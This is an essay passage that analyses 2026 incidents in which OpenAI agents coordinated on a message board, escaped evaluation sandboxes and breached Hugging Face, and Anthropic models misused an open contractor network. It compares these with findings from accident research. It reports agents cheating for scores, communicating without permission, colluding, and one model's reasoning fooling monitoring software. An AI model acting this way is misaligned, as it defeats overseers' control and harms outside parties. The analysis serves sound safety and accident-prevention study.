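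OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July failure didn't know about the agents' message board or grasp why it mattered that the agents were communicating. Yet one team had seen message-board activity almost six weeks earlier, and the technical report suggests that the staff on call had come across the board in June. This is the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA. Barkett and colleagues cite the incident in their discussion of false assurance, as evidence of what agents can do. It is better used as evidence of structural secrecy, and is much stronger evidence of that than the resignations they rely on, because OpenAI itself has disclosed who knew and who didn't.

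Another warning did reach OpenAI's top executives. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed them months before the incident, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The problem here was production pressure rather than secrecy. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies answer safety objections in writing, but these two employees seem to have had an answer. They would have needed another of the paper's recommendations, a way to take the objection to someone outside the chain of managers who wanted the release.

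*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) counts 64 days from the first sighting to the day OpenAI found the last of the research models still running. It describes the early signs as "ignored", which goes further than OpenAI's account. The company has said that a team saw the activity in May, but not what the team did about it.

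### What the investigators examined

OpenAI's technical report concentrates on technical lessons, and the company says it is still reviewing its process for responding to such incidents. For a separate analysis by METR and Redwood Research, three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, mostly studying the period from 7 to 13 July (METR, 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at those days. Earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. The period they were asked to study therefore began on the day the evaluations resumed, after the sighting in May and the decision in June not to stop.

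That scope made sense for researchers who wanted to know why the agents behaved as they did, but an accident investigator would have started with earlier events and asked about the people involved.

| Event | What OpenAI has disclosed | What an accident investigator would ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet in May | A team saw it, but leaders in July did not know what it meant | Whom did the team tell, and did any rule require it to tell anyone? |
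| Alarm on 27 June | The staff on call advised against stopping | How many earlier alarms had been false, and who could have overruled the advice? |
| Evaluations resume on 7 July | The security team had closed the routes it knew about | Who approved the restart, and which release was waiting for the results? |
| Choice of tasks | OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Did anyone know whether these tasks had a solution, and who decided to keep running them? |

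After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the access METR wants includes running automated classifiers over a model's training data. For a deeper investigation, researchers would remove parts of the data and see how the model's behaviour changed. A sociologist of accidents looking for root causes would ask for emails, shift records and interviews. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noticed this gap from the AI safety side, complaining in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report gave essentially none of its employees' reasoning.

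### Would accident research have changed the result?

In August OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alarms, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas Vaughan found the reverse at NASA before Challenger. It also gives the staff on call something like the authority of the sailor who could suspend flights. Accident researchers had published both ideas by 1996, but OpenAI evidently had no rule this clear in June 2026.

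A pause on 27 June might still have achieved little, because OpenAI more or less tried one a week later. It took the service offline, repaired it and restarted the evaluations within two days, and the agents got out again through a weakness nobody at the company knew about. A pause would have helped only if people had used the time to find out what the agents were doing. If whoever approved the restart had known that agents had been sharing ways to get out since May, they would probably have waited or found a way to keep the agents apart.

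That makes the cost plausible, and it is the best candidate on the AI side, but it is unproven. Managers with a release date to meet might have restarted the tests anyway. NASA had more reason than any other organization to use the findings in Vaughan's book on its first space shuttle loss. In 2003, seven years after the book came out, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and the official investigation found many of the same organizational failings.

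OpenAI also had a technical safeguard that it didn't use on these evaluations. AI safety researchers had invented the right tool, software that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and OpenAI was already running it elsewhere, but somebody had to decide where to turn it on. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

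### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's four incidents were organizationally simpler because all of them occurred in hacking tests built by one contractor, Irregular. Neither firm knew that Irregular's test network was connected to the internet. The contractor's mistakes affected at least two competitors, since the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta blamed Irregular when one of Meta's models broke into a real company.

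A confidential reporting system like aviation's might have carried a warning from one company to the other, but this is speculative, because such a system can't circulate an incident that nobody has noticed. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents took place in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting records to show METR. Its first search, of about 141,000 test runs, had missed it.

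There is a stronger case that Leveson's methods would have helped. An analyst using them would have asked how the engineers knew that the network was closed, and how they would have found out if it wasn't. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records, and only afterwards. The company believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so checking the connection would almost certainly have changed the result.

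But any network engineer could have told Anthropic to check a connection, without drawing on accident research. The company's first report on the incidents shows that it knew the principle of layered defence, but it hadn't applied the principle to a contractor's tests. A systematic hazard analysis might have drawn attention to the boundary between the two firms, where each could assume that the other had checked. The separation between the fields plausibly contributed to this failure, but an ordinary oversight explains more of it.

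### The case for blaming the models

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs a model as an agent. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers had rerun parts of the worst incident, which involved the model Claude Mythos 5. They gave the model clearer signs that the internet was real, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a reconstruction of a test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Since the models behaved differently in the same situation, the set-up can't be the whole explanation.

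At OpenAI, too, some agents read the message board and refused to take part. The company blames the other agents' behaviour on four habits: cheating for a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals. Mowshowitz thinks even this account makes the problem sound too ordinary.

Others see a security failure. In the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, the engineer Junade Ali observes that OpenAI had given indirect internet access to an agent built for hacking. Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to start with management's decisions, and warn that talk of "rogue" agents will help the company build its defence. They have a good point about liability, since nobody can fine a model. But they also describe the agents' outputs as simply the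 result of human processes and decisions, which doesn't help an engineer decide whether to improve the network or the model.

In Anthropic's incidents, harm required both an open connection and a model that would misuse it. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 tests have an open connection. A model that does harm in 80% of those tests would do harm 8 times, and one that does harm in 30% would do harm 3 times. Closing nine of the ten connections would reduce the first model's total to 0.8 on average, and also switching to the second model would reduce it to 0.3. Only the two percentages come from Anthropic, which doubts how well they carry over from a simulation to the real world. Since either change alone would prevent most of the harm, it makes no sense to divide the blame between the network and the model.

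OpenAI's incident doesn't fit that calculation, because its agents made their own openings. As agents improve, fewer networks will be reliably closed to them, and the model's conduct will matter more. But OpenAI found that the same model's tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary users get. This supports Leveson's view that safety depends on the whole system.

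The unsolved tasks show how much the two readings overlap. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, 93% came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Each of those was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the other 700. OpenAI now plans to train its agents to stop safely when a task is impossible. Anthropic has asked its testing partners to confirm beforehand that every challenge can be solved. Each company could usefully adopt the other's measure too.

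These findings limit how much AI developers could have lost by neglecting accident research. Interviews with OpenAI's staff could explain why the evaluations resumed, but not why some agents joined the attack and others declined.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

Organizations sometimes stop a release in time. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

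Technical safety researchers could fairly claim this as a success. They had built tests that a model could fail, and when a model failed, the company canceled a planned release. Nothing suggests that anyone involved had consulted accident research, so a company can act on bad news without it.

The decision is weaker evidence of OpenAI's habits than it looks, because it came two months after a public failure, while several authorities were investigating the company. It also can't count as a prevented accident, because nobody knows what the model would have done, a problem high reliability researchers have always had with their cases. Resilience engineers would still want to study the decision as closely as the July breach. They would ask who first doubted the model, how firm the release date was, and whether the same test result would have stopped a release in May.

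Anthropic had stopped work earlier in the year, before any public scandal. In February it discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. By spring it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, so in April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for repair. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic was approaching what resilience engineers call saturation. Woods recommends adapting before a system reaches that point, which Anthropic seems to have worked out for itself.

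Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training tasks as false alarms, and Anthropic's safety campaign overlooked evaluations, especially those run by contractors. An accident researcher might have asked which activities the campaign left out. It is uncertain whether Anthropic would have listened, or whether the answer would have included a contractor's network.

### What accident researchers may have missed

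Woods's December 2025 talk on misbehaving AI agents is one indication that accident researchers don't follow AI closely. Its evidence comes from aircraft automation and from failures of cloud services, such as the Amazon outage of October 2025. The text of the slides doesn't mention any AI laboratory or language model.

Parts of the talk anticipated 2026 well. Woods warned that more capable agents would do more damage when they misbehaved. He also presented a study of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, which found that automatic systems can hide one another's faults from the crew. Anthropic found something similar in September when it tested new monitoring software on records of its incidents. The software would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. A language model can apparently mask a fault by arguing, whereas an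 aircraft's autopilot can do so by quietly compensating for it. Future catalogues of monitoring failures should include masking by argument.

In other respects the talk now looks dated. Woods mainly worried that agents would fail to coordinate, but OpenAI's agents coordinated well enough to divide up the work of an attack, though they also got in one another's way. He also said that developers overestimate their algorithms' competence. In July, OpenAI's staff underestimated their agents' competence, at least at hacking, and trusted controls that the agents could get past.

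AI safety researchers had done relevant work by then. Dung and Mai had listed collusion between AI systems among the ways that safety techniques can fail, and reward hacking had been a standard topic since *Concrete Problems*. Woods proposes testing how well agents coordinate when events disrupt their work. Someone who had read about collusion would also test whether agents meant to be separate stay separate. It is therefore plausible that the separation has left accident researchers with an outdated picture of AI, but there is no evidence that this has harmed a hospital or an airline. A single talk, given seven months before the incident, is also weak evidence about a whole field. Most accident researchers study industries that have little to do with frontier AI, and those who apply Leveson's methods to AI agents know the technology well.

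The separation may also have limited accident researchers' access to AI laboratories. AI companies have given extensive access to people who study models. METR's agreement with Anthropic, for example, lasts at least eight weeks and allows employees to share confidential information. Accident researchers might have got some access of this kind if they had known more about AI and more people in the field. Secrecy may be the larger obstacle. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three people dismissed by OpenAI say the company punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says that they mishandled sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees who have followed the dispute may hesitate to talk to an interviewer.

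The claim that accident researchers have lost influence over policy is speculative. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries into the Hugging Face incident by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Bodies like these mostly investigate who broke the law rather than how to prevent the next accident, and it is hard to say whether they would have called on accident researchers who knew more about AI. Some evidence also counts against the claim, since Rismani helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and most proposals for reporting AI incidents refer to aviation.

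### The costs of closer contact

Closer contact would take time, which is the only drawback the evidence clearly shows. Rismani recorded spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis. A company that spent as long on each of 200 evaluations a year would need up to 2,400 hours, or somewhat more than one person's working year. That is little compared with the 150 engineers Anthropic reassigned. Delay may matter more than labour, since a model can change in training before the analysts finish their diagrams.

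False analogies could do more harm. OpenAI's breach resembles the Challenger disaster, with early warning signs, a worried minority and a decision to proceed. But unlike Challenger's rubber seals, AI agents can search for a way around a fix. OpenAI's security team closed the routes it knew about, as a good maintenance crew would, and the agents found another within about a day of the restart. An adviser who had only worked with machinery might also have approved the restart.

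An organizational reading can also divert attention from the model. Anthropic's first report, with its blameless review and emphasis on the test set-up, was an account many accident researchers would welcome. It also expressed "cautious optimism" that better controls, along with continued work on alignment, would deal with the risk. Two months later, the company decided that it had too readily believed its models' statements about their situation. Accident researchers had no part in this mistake, and Anthropic corrected it quickly, so the case makes harm from borrowed analogies plausible but does not demonstrate it.

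The most familiar danger is paperwork that reassures people without protecting them. The Nimrod inquiry found this problem in military aviation, and it is plausible in AI. Barkett and colleagues warn that an organization can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster, so new rules are unlikely to be enough by themselves. OpenAI is now writing a protocol that defines which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who decides when to restart. On 27 June the alarm sounded and the staff on call investigated it and gave their advice, so anyone who later checked that day's paperwork could have concluded that the procedure had worked.
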